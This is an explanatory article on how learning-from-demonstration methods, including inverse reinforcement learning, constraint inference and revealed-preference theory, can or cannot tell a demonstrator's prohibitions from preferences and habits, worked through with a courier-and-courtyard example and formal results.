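# Telling prohibition apart from preference and habit in human demonstration data

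## What can it mean that a demonstrator never takes an action?

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from records of people doing it. Each record, or demonstration, is a sequence of situations and the action the person took in each, such as a driver's turns across a city or the motions of a hand setting down a mug. Engineers use demonstrations because many tasks are easier to show than to specify. For example, nobody has a ready formula for how well a robot has cleaned a table or scrambled an egg. This example, taken from earlier work, appears in Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that compares how economists and computer scientists infer what people want from what they do.

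A demonstrator may never take an action because a rule forbids it, because they dislike it, or because they have always done the job another way. The action is missing from the data in all three cases, but the right behaviour for the learner can differ sharply once circumstances change. A robot that mistakes a ban for a dislike will break the ban when the benefit is large enough, while one that mistakes a habit for a ban will keep refusing a useful action needlessly.

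### A courier and a courtyard

Suppose a courier carries parcels every day from a depot to an office on the far side of a courtyard. Walking across the courtyard would save a minute, but the courier always walks around it. A delivery robot trained only on a few months of the courier's routes is about to take over the job.

A courier may always go around a cobbled yard because a sign at the gate forbids crossing it. A prohibition excludes an action whatever the person stands to gain from it. Or the courier might dislike the cobbles because they rattle a loaded trolley. This preference has a limited strength, so a large enough gain outweighs it. The courier might also have started going around years ago, when builders had dug up the yard, and never stopped. A habit is past behaviour that one person repeats regardless of what its result is worth now.

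*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) describes how some reward-based theories model the difference between habit and deliberate choice. In these theories, a planner compares the likely results of each action, while someone acting from habit relies on a stored estimate of how well each action turned out in the past. The courier's stored estimate for crossing dates from when the builders were there, and it stays uncorrected because the courier never crosses.

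Engineers' labels are a poor guide to whether an avoided action reflects a prohibition, a preference or a habit. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for robots that adapt to individual users, lists "avoid a particular area of the table" as a preference, although the instruction works as a distance constraint on the robot's whole path. A user might give that instruction out of taste or because the varnish there is still wet.

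A habit belongs to one person. If every courier in town goes round and nobody minds when one doesn't, the detour is a custom. If people would frown at a courier who crossed, or report one, it is a norm, even without a sign at the gate. Leibo and colleagues base their theory on a similar distinction, in which a convention is a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent, and behaviour becomes normative when a widely shared convention of approval or disapproval backs it. Such sanctions range from a smile to a prison sentence, and much of their force comes from what bystanders learn from them. Telling a friend that the prime minister behaved badly does nothing to the prime minister, but the friend learns what people expect of someone in that office.

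A norm can discourage an action without ruling it out. A courier with an urgent parcel, for example, might accept a few frowns. Leibo and colleagues use a thought example to show how a request and a prohibition differ in strength and reach. Alice likes apples and sees one on the table. If a friend asked her to save it for him, she would probably leave it this once. A memory that eating apples is forbidden should weigh more heavily and come back to her on many other occasions involving apples.

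### No occasion, or no idea

A learner first has to rule out the possibility that the courier never had a reason to cross the courtyard. If all the parcels went to shops along the outer street, the learner can't infer anything from the lack of crossings in the record. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a grid in which a demonstrator takes extra steps to reach its goal. A ban on cells in the central row explains the extra steps. Bans in the top and bottom rows fit the same path equally well, but they have little influence on what the demonstrator does. One common remedy is to accept only the smallest set of bans that accounts for the behaviour.

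The evidence, then, is a shortcut that the person could have taken but didn't. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, turn this into a procedure. Their program learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves, generates nearby routes that would have scored higher, and uses them as synthetic examples of what the hidden constraint rules out. In its main form, the method assumes that the demonstrator's goal is known, which is a strong assumption outside the laboratory. If the courier posted a letter at the corner every morning, and the program's description of the job omits the letter, the program will wrongly count the extra minute as a sacrifice.

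The other possibility is that the courier did not know, or did not believe, that crossing was possible. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a similar courtyard. Alice wants coffee and would much rather get it from a bakery than from a fast-food place. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only through buildings she does not realise are unlocked, so she buys her coffee at the other place. An observer who overlooks her ignorance concludes that she prefers the fast-food place.

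The researchers turned the story into mazes and compared two programs. One inferred only what a simulated walker wanted, assuming the walker knew the map. The other inferred both what the walker wanted and what it knew. In the hardest case, the walker preferred a pink goal but had not noticed the passages, so it reached pink in only one of three mazes. The first program put high confidence in the wrong goal, while the second identified the right one. Of 100 people who judged the same walks, 70 per cent got this case right, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the other three cases. People evidently do allow for a walker's ignorance, but they judge less reliably than when the walker is fully informed. The programs had an easier task than they would in real life, because the researchers knew in advance which feature a walker might overlook.

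Inattention can also add actions that a better-informed person would avoid. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated drivers who tended to ignore ice and drove straight over patches that a fully attentive driver steered round. They found that a method that fits only the driver's goals can fail to recover such behaviour. A single detour can also have several possible explanations. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider a walker who takes the long way to a vegetarian café. The walker may like the walk, may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed, or may be keeping away from a doughnut shop on the direct route. When people knew that the walker had accurate information and had chosen the café twice before, they rated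 avoiding temptation as the most plausible reason.

### What each explanation predicts

Even after the learner has ruled out both innocent explanations, the demonstrator may be avoiding the action because of a prohibition, a preference or a habit. A courier may go around a gate that has a no-entry sign, for example, without the sign being the reason. The three causes can lead to different behavior when circumstances change, which helps the learner tell them apart.

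| What changes | Prohibition | Preference | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hurry grows | The courier still goes round, however late | The courier crosses once the minute matters more than the cobbles | The courier still goes round |
| The sign comes down | The courier starts to cross | The courier still goes round | The courier still goes round |
| Roadworks close the usual route | The courier looks for a third way, or waits | The courier crosses, unless a third way is less trouble than the cobbles | The courier has to choose afresh, and probably crosses |
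| A different courier takes over | The newcomer also goes round | The newcomer goes round only if they share the dislike | The newcomer crosses, having no such routine |
| Someone crosses in public | Onlookers object, or a guard issues a fine | Nobody minds | Nobody minds, though regulars may be surprised |

The first two rows are enough to separate the three columns if the learner can observe both. A courier under a ban responds to the sign but not to the hurry, one with a dislike responds to the hurry but not to the sign, and one with a habit responds to neither. In practice, though, a courier with a strong dislike and only a mild hurry also keeps to the same route. A courier who has obeyed the sign for ten years may keep going round after it comes down, either out of habit or because they haven't noticed that it has gone. An onlooker also has trouble telling habit from purposeful behaviour,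 which is why *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) takes its examples of habits from questionnaires and earlier behavioural research.

### When copying is enough

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to copy them. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this method, behaviour cloning, as fitting a rule that maps each situation to the action the expert took there. Copying may be enough for the courier's round. As long as the streets, the sign and the urgency of the parcels stay the same, a robot that copies the courier goes round and delivers the parcels, whatever the courier's reasons were. Banerjee and colleagues also describe copying as effective when data are plentiful and new situations resemble the old ones.

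Then roadworks close the outer street. The record includes no morning like this, so the robot has no example to follow, and the table gives different predictions for what the courier would have done. Even without roadworks, a robot that copies the courier can fail, because small errors add up and lead it into situations the courier never showed it. The textbook's standard remedy is to let the learner act, ask the expert what to do in the situations it reached, and train again. This would teach the robot what to do when the outer street is closed, but not how to handle the next change, because the courier's answer supplies another action to copy without the reason for it.

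The alternative is to infer what the person wanted. In the textbook's example, an expert shows a robot how to drive quickly across a city. A robot that copies the expert learns to turn right at a certain junction but has nothing to copy at junctions the expert never visited. It does better if it learns that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, because it can then choose among roads that are new to it. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics. Denmark has taxed new cars so heavily for so long and with so little variation that past behaviour alone cannot show what a tax cut would do. Economists therefore estimated what Danish car owners want and computed how they would behave under other taxes. They calculated that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off and cut emissions.

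Such predictions are reliable only if the demonstrator was acting on a preference. If the courier was instead obeying the sign, a robot that has estimated how much the courier dislikes cobbles will predict the wrong response to an urgent parcel.

### The same question in symbols

Researchers write all this in a common notation. A state s describes the situation, such as standing at the gate with a parcel, and an action a is what the person does there. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, so the courier's policy has π(cross | at the gate) = 0. A reward function r(s, a) is a number for how good an action is for the person in that state. The reward of a whole route τ is the sum

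r(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

People do not always take the best route, and the maximum entropy model allows for that. In its simplest form it makes each route exponentially more likely the higher its reward:

P(τ) ∝ exp(r(τ))

Suppose the only two routes are crossing, worth 10, and going round, worth 9. The courier should then cross on about 73 days in 100. Ten detours in a row would have a probability of about two in a million, so something must be missing from the rewards. Evans and colleagues use a version of this model that multiplies each action's value by a factor α, which ranges from 0 for random choice to infinity for a person who never errs.

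Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the missing piece in the reward function. Given a set of demonstrations D, it picks the rewards that make them most likely:

r̂ = argmax over r of P(D | r)

A penalty of 5 for crossing would raise the probability of those ten detours to 83 per cent. The approach has worked well for routes. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) fitted a model of this kind to more than 100,000 miles driven by over 25 taxi drivers and used it to predict a driver's next turn, route and destination. Rawat and Rust report that applying the approach to 110 million Google Maps trips improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

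A constraint is a separate object from a reward. Let the cost c(s, a) be 1 for crossing the courtyard and 0 for anything else. Zhang and colleagues define a hard constraint as one that holds at every step with certainty:

P(c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ 0) = 1 for every t

A soft constraint, in the form that Liu and colleagues give, limits only the expected total, so that an occasional crossing is acceptable if the average stays below a threshold ε:

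E[c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + …] ≤ ε

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) works out the consequences of choosing a built-in ban or a learned reluctance for an agent that learns from people's reactions. If people never reward an action, the agent's probability of taking it after n experiences is α/(α + β + n), where α and β are its starting assumptions (this α is not the noise factor above). If both equal 1, the probability falls to 1 per cent after 98 experiences and never reaches zero. A built-in ban is the limiting case of an infinitely strong starting assumption. An agent with this ban never commits the violation, but it can never find out that the ban was a mistake.

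Constraint inference, finally, usually takes the reward function as known and searches for the set C of forbidden states or actions that best explains the record:

Ĉ = argmax over C of P(D | r, C)

Any route through C, the set of forbidden places, gets probability zero, which raises the probability of the remaining routes. If C includes the courtyard, the only route left is the one around it, so the courier's ten detours have probability one. The search has to keep C small, or it would forbid everything the courier never did.

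Both a ban and a large enough penalty fit the record. Liu and colleagues show why the difference matters. Suppose crossing carries a penalty of 1.5, so that it is worth 8.5 against 9 for going round. A robot that always takes the better route goes round, as it would under a ban. If the outer street then becomes slower, so that going round is worth only 8, the robot with the penalty crosses the courtyard and the robot with the ban does not. More mornings like the old ones would not have shown which robot was right. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves in general that if two possible worlds produce identical records but require different actions, any procedure that relies on the records alone will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however long the records grow.

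## Can behaviour alone tell a prohibition from a strong dislike?

Behaviour alone can sometimes distinguish a prohibition from a strong dislike, but this depends more on how the demonstrator chooses than on how long the record is. If people choose a little noisily, as in the maximum entropy model, a rule that limits how often they do something produces the same behaviour as a weaker liking for it, while an absolute ban becomes detectable with enough observations. Roughly the reverse is true if people always take the best option, because a limit can then be detected but an absolute ban looks the same as a strong dislike. A few rules, such as a rule against taking the last apple in a bowl, lead to choices that no fixed set of likes and dislikes could produce.

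### A limit that looks like a penalty

Take a milder version of the rule about the courtyard. The porter lets the courier cross, but on no more than three mornings in four on average. This is a soft constraint, a ration rather than a ban. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a person under limits of this kind behaves exactly like a person under no limits whose reward for the rationed action is lower by some fixed amount. In their notation:

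RL_F(r) = RL_M(r − Ψξ*)

The left side is the best behaviour for someone with reward r who must stay within the limits F. The right side is the best behaviour for someone who may do anything physically possible (M) but whose reward is reduced by Ψξ*. Ψ marks the actions that count towards each limit, and ξ* is the penalty, zero or more, for each unit of those actions.

The result needs two assumptions. The first, Slater's condition, is that the person can stay strictly within the limits and still give every action some chance. The second is that exactly one way of behaving is best. The researchers ensure this by including a "strictly convex" term in what the person maximises, which gives the person a reason to mix actions. In the maximum entropy model, this term is a bonus for randomness.

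Their smallest example has one decision and two actions, like the courier's choice. Suppose going round is worth 0 and crossing is worth 2. Without a limit, the courier would cross with probability e²/(1 + e²), or about 0.88. The porter's ration allows crossing on only 75 per cent of mornings, so the courier uses all of it. A second courier has no ration but values crossing at only log 3, or about 1.10. Since e to the power log 3 is 3, this courier crosses with probability 3/(1 + 3), which is also 75 per cent. Replacing the first courier's ration with a penalty of about 0.90 on crossing, the difference between 2 and 1.10, would make the two couriers identical.

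A real courier on a ration might keep count and take the detour every fourth morning, which would leave a pattern. The courier in the model decides independently each day with the same odds, so even the order of the crossings gives no clue.

The two couriers behave differently only when their conditions change. If the porter lifts the ration, the rationed courier rises to 88 per cent and the lukewarm one stays at 75. If the parcels become more urgent, so that crossing gains another point, the rationed courier stays at 75 per cent and the lukewarm one rises to 89. A robot that had learned a lower reward instead of the ration would respond wrongly to both changes.

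A ration can also have no visible effect on behaviour. If crossing is worth only half a point more to a courier than the alternative, the courier crosses on about 62 per cent of mornings and never reaches the limit. A learner would estimate this courier's reward correctly and have no reason to suspect a rule until a week of urgent parcels made the courier reach the limit.

### Which rewards fit, and which carry over

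It would seem to help if somebody simply told the learner about the ration. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume just that. Their learner knows which actions the rules limit and by how much, and has to find only the reward. Even then many rewards fit. The researchers proved that a pattern of behaviour μ, meaning how often the person takes each action in each situation, is optimal for a reward r exactly when

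r ∈ ∂f(μ) + U + C(μ) + E(μ)

The learner can compute the term ∂f(μ) from the frequencies. In the maximum entropy model, this term comes from the logarithm of each action's probability, so frequencies of 75 and 25 per cent give a gap of log 3.

The set U holds changes to the reward that cancel out along every route, which researchers call potential shaping. Suppose rewards lose a tenth of their weight with each step, and we add 3 points to everything the courier does at the gate and take 2.7 points off every step that leads there. The gain comes one step after the loss, so the two cancel out and no route becomes more attractive than before.

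C(μ) concerns limits that the person has used up in full. The learner can add any amount to the reward of a rationed action without changing the fit, so the data can't show how much the person wants it. For example, the courier who crosses on 75 per cent of mornings under the porter's rule may value the short cut at 1.10, 2 or 200. E(μ) concerns actions that the person never takes. The learner can subtract any amount from the reward of these actions, so the data can't show how much the person dislikes them.

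The choice among these rewards matters as soon as the robot leaves the conditions of the demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that, for the maximum entropy model and others like it, a learned reward is guaranteed to carry over to every possible limit, and to small changes in where actions lead, only if it matches the person's own reward up to a constant, meaning the same number added to every action in every situation. Potential shaping fails this condition because it cancels only while the map stays the same. If a step that used to end at the gate now sometimes ends in the street, the 2.7 points and the 3 points no longer match. Rewards that differ by some amount in C(μ) fail when the porter lifts the ration. If the learner allows any reward function and there is more than one situation, the record never narrows the candidates enough to meet the condition.

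The paper also tests a solution in a small gridworld. The learner assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and picks the features so that no combination of them can imitate either potential shaping or the cost of a rationed action. The record then determines the reward exactly. For the courier, this could mean assuming that only minutes and delivered parcels matter. The method would then separate the rule from a dislike of the courtyard only by assuming that there is no such dislike, which is what the learner was trying to detect. In the example with two actions, the learner cannot even pick such features, because a constant plus a multiple of the crossing cost can reproduce any pair of rewards.

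Longer records help a learner match the demonstrator's behaviour, which is a different problem from telling a prohibition from a strong dislike. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculate how many demonstrations guarantee a close match. With ten features and rewards between −1 and 1, about 19,000 demonstrations are enough for a shortfall of at most 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence. The guarantee covers a learner that works under the same limits and on the same map as the demonstrator, so it doesn't apply if those limits change.

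The ambiguity is not always harmful, though. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call the rewards that fit the evidence the feasible set, and point out that most methods pick one of them arbitrarily and treat it as the truth. They propose choosing the behaviour with the smallest worst-case loss across the set, and using that loss to measure how far the evidence falls short for a given purpose.

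Suppose the robot has narrowed the candidates to two: a rationed courier for whom crossing is worth 2 points more than going round, and a free one for whom it is worth 1.10 points more. If the ration ends and nothing else changes, crossing is the better route for both, so the robot doesn't need to know which candidate is right. If rain also makes crossing 1.5 points worse, crossing becomes 0.5 points better than going round for the rationed courier and 0.4 points worse for the free one. Under Lazzati and Metelli's rule, the robot should then cross about 56 per cent of the time, which limits the expected loss to 0.22 points a trip whichever candidate is right.

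### An action that never happens

An absolute ban needs separate treatment because a limit of zero leaves no slack, which breaks the first assumption behind the penalty result. For the courier who values crossing at 2, imitating a limit of 75 per cent takes a penalty of 0.9, a limit of 5 per cent takes 4.9, and a limit of 0.1 per cent takes 8.9, but no finite penalty can imitate a limit of zero.

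The reason lies in the formula for choices in the maximum entropy model:

π(a | s) = exp(q(s, a)/β) / Σ exp(q(s, a′)/β)

Here q(s, a) is the value of an action, including everything that follows from it, the sum runs over the available actions a′, and β sets how noisy the person's choices are. An exponential is never zero, so every possible action has a nonzero probability. A courier who merely hates the cobbles will therefore cross them eventually, so with unlimited data the learner could distinguish that courier from one who always obeys a ban and never crosses.

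This depends on knowing β. Suppose crossing is worth one point less than going round. The courier then crosses on 27 per cent of trips if β is 1, but on only 0.1 per cent if β is 0.145. A very consistent courier with a weak dislike can therefore look identical to an erratic one with a strong dislike. The argument also assumes that people obey bans perfectly. If they sometimes break rules by mistake or in a hurry, there is a small chance of crossing even under a ban.

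The answer also depends on the form of the noise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour repeat their example with two actions and no ration, first with the entropy bonus and then with a term based on the squares of the probabilities. The action worth 2 points less still happens 12 per cent of the time with entropy but never happens with squares, where a gap of 1 point would be enough to rule it out. A learner that assumed the wrong kind of noise would mistake a moderate dislike for a ban, and more data would only increase its confidence in that mistake.

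The simplest assumption is that people choose without noise and always take the best option. A large enough dislike then leaves the same record as a ban, however many trips there are. But the ration becomes easier to detect. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which the better action is worth 1 point more but a limit allows it at most 75 per cent of the time, so the person takes it exactly that often. If the learner tries to explain this with a penalty on the action, a penalty below 1 predicts that the person always takes it, and a penalty above 1 predicts that they never do. A penalty of exactly 1 makes the person indifferent, which allows 75 per cent but also any other figure, including ones that break the limit.

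| How the courier chooses | A ration of three mornings in four | An absolute ban |
|---|---|---|
| With maximum entropy noise | Same record as a weaker liking for crossing | Differs from any finite dislike, given enough trips |
| Always the best option | Differs from a dislike, unless the courier is exactly indifferent | Same record as any dislike that outweighs the minute saved |

### How many trips it takes

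Even in the favourable case, a real record may be too short to tell a prohibition from a strong dislike. If a dislike leaves a chance p of crossing on each trip, and the trips are independent, the probability of seeing no crossing in n trips is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 5 per cent chance per trip, this probability is 0.36 for 20 trips, so a record of that length without a crossing is hardly evidence of a prohibition. For 100 trips it is 0.006, and a dislike of that strength is no longer a good explanation. With a 0.1 per cent chance per trip, the probability is still 0.37 for 1,000 trips.

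The table uses the courier's earlier figures, 10 for crossing and 9 for going round, and subtracts a dislike of the cobbles from the 10. The last column gives the number of trips at which the probability of taking the detour every time falls to 5 per cent or less.

| Dislike of the cobbles, in points | Chance of crossing per trip | No crossing in 20 trips | No crossing in 100 trips | Trips needed |
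|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 5% | 0.36 | 0.006 | 59 |
| 5 | 1.8% | 0.70 | 0.16 | 166 |
| 7.9 | 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 2,995 |

At one trip per working day, 2,995 trips take about twelve years. Each further point of dislike multiplies the number of trips needed by roughly 2.7, so the strongest dislikes, which a learner is most likely to confuse with a ban, are also the hardest to rule out.

A learner that weighs the two explanations against each other does a little better than one that waits for proof. If it starts with even odds between a ban and the 5 per cent dislike, it should give the ban a probability of 74 per cent after 20 detours and above 99 per cent after 100. Against the 0.1 per cent dislike, the probability reaches only 73 per cent after 1,000 detours. These figures hold only if the learner knows how strong the dislike would be. In practice it has to consider a range of strengths,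 and no number of detours can rule out the strongest dislikes.

The comparison also inherently favours a ban, because a record of unbroken detours is less likely under any finite dislike than under a ban. Constraint inference usually avoids the comparison by assuming the reward is known, which fixes any dislike before the search for constraints begins. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) give the reason for this assumption: different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations.

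The formula's other weak point is that it assumes each choice is independent. Suppose a courier decides in the first week that the cobbles are too much trouble, and from then on avoids them out of habit. The formula would count a hundred recorded detours as overwhelming evidence, even though the courier made only one decision.

### Rules that no ranking can imitate

So far we have assumed that each action has a fixed value and asked only whether a rule or a penalty kept the person from taking it. Economists encountered a related problem in revealed preference theory, which infers what people like from what they choose. The theory normally requires choices to be consistent, in the sense that someone who picks an option from a menu should still pick it when other options are removed.

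Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms. One of his examples is a dinner guest looking at a fruit basket. With one apple left, the guest politely takes nothing. With two apples left, the guest takes one. Written as choices from menus:

C({nothing, apple}) = {nothing}

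C({nothing, apple, another apple}) = {apple}

A single ranking would have to put taking nothing above taking the apple to fit the first line, and the reverse to fit the second. No ranking can do both, yet the guest's behaviour is sensible. Sen's other well-known case is a person who learned as a child never to take the largest slice of cake.

The cake rule produces a distinctive pattern of choices, which *Norm-Constrained Choices* (Xu, 2007) states as a formal condition. In its model, a person first rejects whatever the norm excludes and then takes the best of what remains. Suppose there are a small, a medium and a large slice, and the person likes cake. They take the small slice when offered small and medium, or small and large, but the medium slice when offered all three. No fixed ranking of the slices can explain these three choices, because a slice chosen over each of the others in a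 pair would also be chosen from all three. Adding a penalty to any slice only produces another fixed ranking, so it can't explain them either.

A fixed ranking can't explain the guest's choices even if we allow for noise. In the maximum entropy model, adding a large slice doesn't change the odds between the small slice and the medium one. If the guest mostly takes the small slice when offered only those two, but mostly takes the medium one when offered all three, the model with fixed rewards is wrong, and observing a few dozen dinners could show this.

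The same thing can happen in the courtyard. Suppose the porter forbids crossing only while a long back alley is open. The courier crosses the courtyard rather than taking the street when the alley is closed, but takes the street when it is open. The courier never uses the alley, yet opening it reverses the choice between the other two routes. A robot could notice this if it recorded which routes were open as well as which one the courier took.

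Baigent and Gaertner (1996), in *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest*, gave a full set of conditions for one such rule, which is to take the second largest item if there is a single largest, and otherwise to take one of the largest. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, object that the formal version refers to the chooser's own ranking. A guest who prefers apples and is offered one apple and one orange would have to take the orange, even if everyone else at the table prefers oranges. A politeness rule needs a standard that everyone at the table can see, such as size.

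Their own approach is more general. They write a norm N as a list of pairs, each made of a menu S and an option that the norm forbids on that menu. For the last apple, the only pair is the menu {nothing, apple} and the option apple. A(S) is the set of options on menu S that the norm does not forbid. The person chooses x from S exactly when x is in A(S) and is at least as good as everything else in A(S).

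When the guest leaves the last apple, a learner that knows the norm should draw no conclusion about whether the guest likes apples, because taking it was not permitted. When the guest takes one of two apples, the learner can conclude that the guest likes an apple at least as much as nothing. Bossert and Suzumura proved that choices fit a norm and a ranking together exactly when the person always chooses any permitted option that earlier choices have shown, directly or through a chain of comparisons, to be at least as good as every other permitted option. With no norms, this becomes the ordinary theory. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, had already described a person who first narrows a menu to the permissible options and then chooses among them, but did not connect the idea to a test on observed choices.

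The test assumes that the learner knows the norm. A learner that must also guess the norm can fit any record perfectly by supposing that, on every menu, the norm forbids every option the person didn't choose. The guest's reversal shows that a fixed ranking can't fully explain the choices, but it doesn't identify the rule. A guest who would rather have nothing than an apple, but thinks it rude to refuse when there is plenty, would make the same two choices as one who likes apples but won't take the last one.

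Yamamori (2013), in *Norm Based Rationalization and the uniqueness of External Norm*, worked out which patterns of choice fit exactly one norm in Bossert and Suzumura's sense. The blanket norm always fits, so no other norm can be the unique fit, and the result is of little help to a learner looking for a rule about apples. Tutić (2015), in *Revealed norm obedience*, uses a narrower model, in which norms prescribe a choice in some situations and the person follows their own preferences in all the others. Narrower models like this are more useful to a learner because some records of choices can contradict them.

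Sen's argument also doesn't help with the simplest kind of rule, a ban on one fixed option. Xu considers a person who refuses certain options wherever they appear, like a shopper who boycotts one brand, and constructs a ranking that puts every refused option below every permitted one. On any menu with a permitted option, this ranking alone predicts what the person chooses. The refusal becomes visible only when nothing else is on offer and the shopper buys nothing. If the record counts buying nothing as an option, a ranking that puts the refused brand below it explains that choice too. A sign that forbids crossing the courtyard on all occasions is a ban of this type, so comparing menus can't show whether the courier is obeying the sign or just likes the cobbles least of all.

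### Describing the options more fully

A reversal between menus doesn't prove that a norm caused it, either. In Sen's own counterexample, a person accepts an invitation to tea at a distant acquaintance's house, but stays at home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine there, because they have learned something about the host from the longer menu. Bossert and Suzumura show that an ordinary ranking can account for this if it covers outcomes and not just the items on offer: tea in a house without drugs comes first, then staying at home, then tea in a house with cocaine, then cocaine.

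Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, extends this reply to all examples of this kind. He argues that the choices look inconsistent only because their descriptions leave out features that matter to the chooser. Taking an apple and leaving one behind is a different act from emptying the basket, so someone can consistently rank the first above taking nothing and the second below it. The fuller description needn't mention any norm, only the facts that a norm would refer to, such as how many apples are left.

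The reply works, but it brings back the original difficulty. "Emptying the basket" is now a fixed option at the bottom of the guest's ranking, and the guest may avoid it because of a rule or because they hate to look greedy. The same redescription is built into the notation of inverse reinforcement learning, since the situation s in a reward r(s, a) can include what is in the basket. Some reward function will therefore fit the guest's choices even if the guest is following a strict rule of manners.

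If every basket is a new situation with its own rewards, the learner can no longer generalise, and the robot learns nothing about pears from a hundred dinners with apples. To generalise, it has to assume that some rewards stay the same from one menu to the next, which is the same kind of restriction that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour needed to identify a reward. Baigent (2007), in *Choice, norms and revealed preference*, reached a compatible view in economics. He showed that choices made under a norm may look like ordinary preference but need not, and concluded that studying particular classes of norms is more fruitful than studying norms in general. The robot would likewise need some idea of the rules it might meet, such as leaving the last piece or the largest one, before the guests' choices could help it decide between them.

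## How can a habit be told from a choice?

The clearest way to tell a habit from a choice is to change what the action is worth to the person and see whether they behave differently. Records of ordinary behaviour seldom include such a change. They can still contain clues, especially in the order of a person's choices, but only if the person has sometimes chosen differently.

Habit is a harder problem than dislike because it changes how the person decides. To tell a ban from a dislike, the learner could assume that the courier compares the routes every morning, and then search for the rewards or rules behind the detour. A courier who acts from habit doesn't compare the routes, so the learner has to work out from one record both what the courier wants and how those wants turn into action.

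### One record, two unknowns

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second unknown a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns behaviour π, and a pair (p, R) fits the person if

p(R) = π

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed behaviour. This planner is an extreme form of habit. For example, it would send a courier round a cobbled courtyard every day, whether the courier loves the cobbles, hates them or doesn't care about delivering parcels.

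More observation doesn't help, because the proof holds even when the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. Guessing wrong can also lead to a large loss. Whatever the learner does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

One way to choose between explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any pair that fits the courier must contain enough information to reproduce the courier's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Three absurd pairs are close to this minimum length because each adds only a few lines of code to the description.

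| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and repeats the observed behaviour | Zero for everything | The courier wants nothing and acts purely from habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the courier does, 0 for anything else | Every step is exactly what the courier wants |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the courier does, 0 for anything else | The courier hates every step and takes it anyway |

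We therefore can't tell pure habit from pure choice by favouring the simpler explanation. We can't even tell what the courier wants from the opposite this way, because reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner seek low rewards instead of high ones gives the same behaviour with a program of almost the same length.

The result depends on using a programming language in which these operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that a realistic account of a person is longer than the absurd ones. Their main argument is that a realistic account needs a lot of detail about biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the realistic account would still only match its mirror image in length.

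### Assumptions that break the tie

People judge every day what others want and when they slip up, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and suggest building some of these assumptions into the learner.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much a few such assumptions help. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't rule out a person who has the opposite goals and consistently acts against them, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner already knows the person's goal in some of the tasks.

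The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around small grids. Some planned perfectly, while others had a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and each type came with and without random noise. The researchers trained a neural network to model how the agents planned, then used it to infer the agents' rewards. They scored each inferred reward by planning with it and measuring how much of the maximum possible reward the plan earned.

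| What the learner assumes | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator always plans optimally | 67% |
| The demonstrator is noisy but otherwise rational | 80% |
| It learns the planner, knowing the goal in some tasks | 90% |
| It learns the planner, starting from a near-optimal one | 86% |
| It learns the planner with neither kind of help | 3% |

Modest assumptions therefore break the tie, and the last row shows how much the result depends on them. The neural network only approximates planning, which itself lowered performance. For perfectly optimal demonstrators, the learned planner earned about 87 per cent, while an exact planner that assumed the demonstrators were optimal earned 98 per cent. When noise was added to the same demonstrators, the exact planner earned only 9 per cent.

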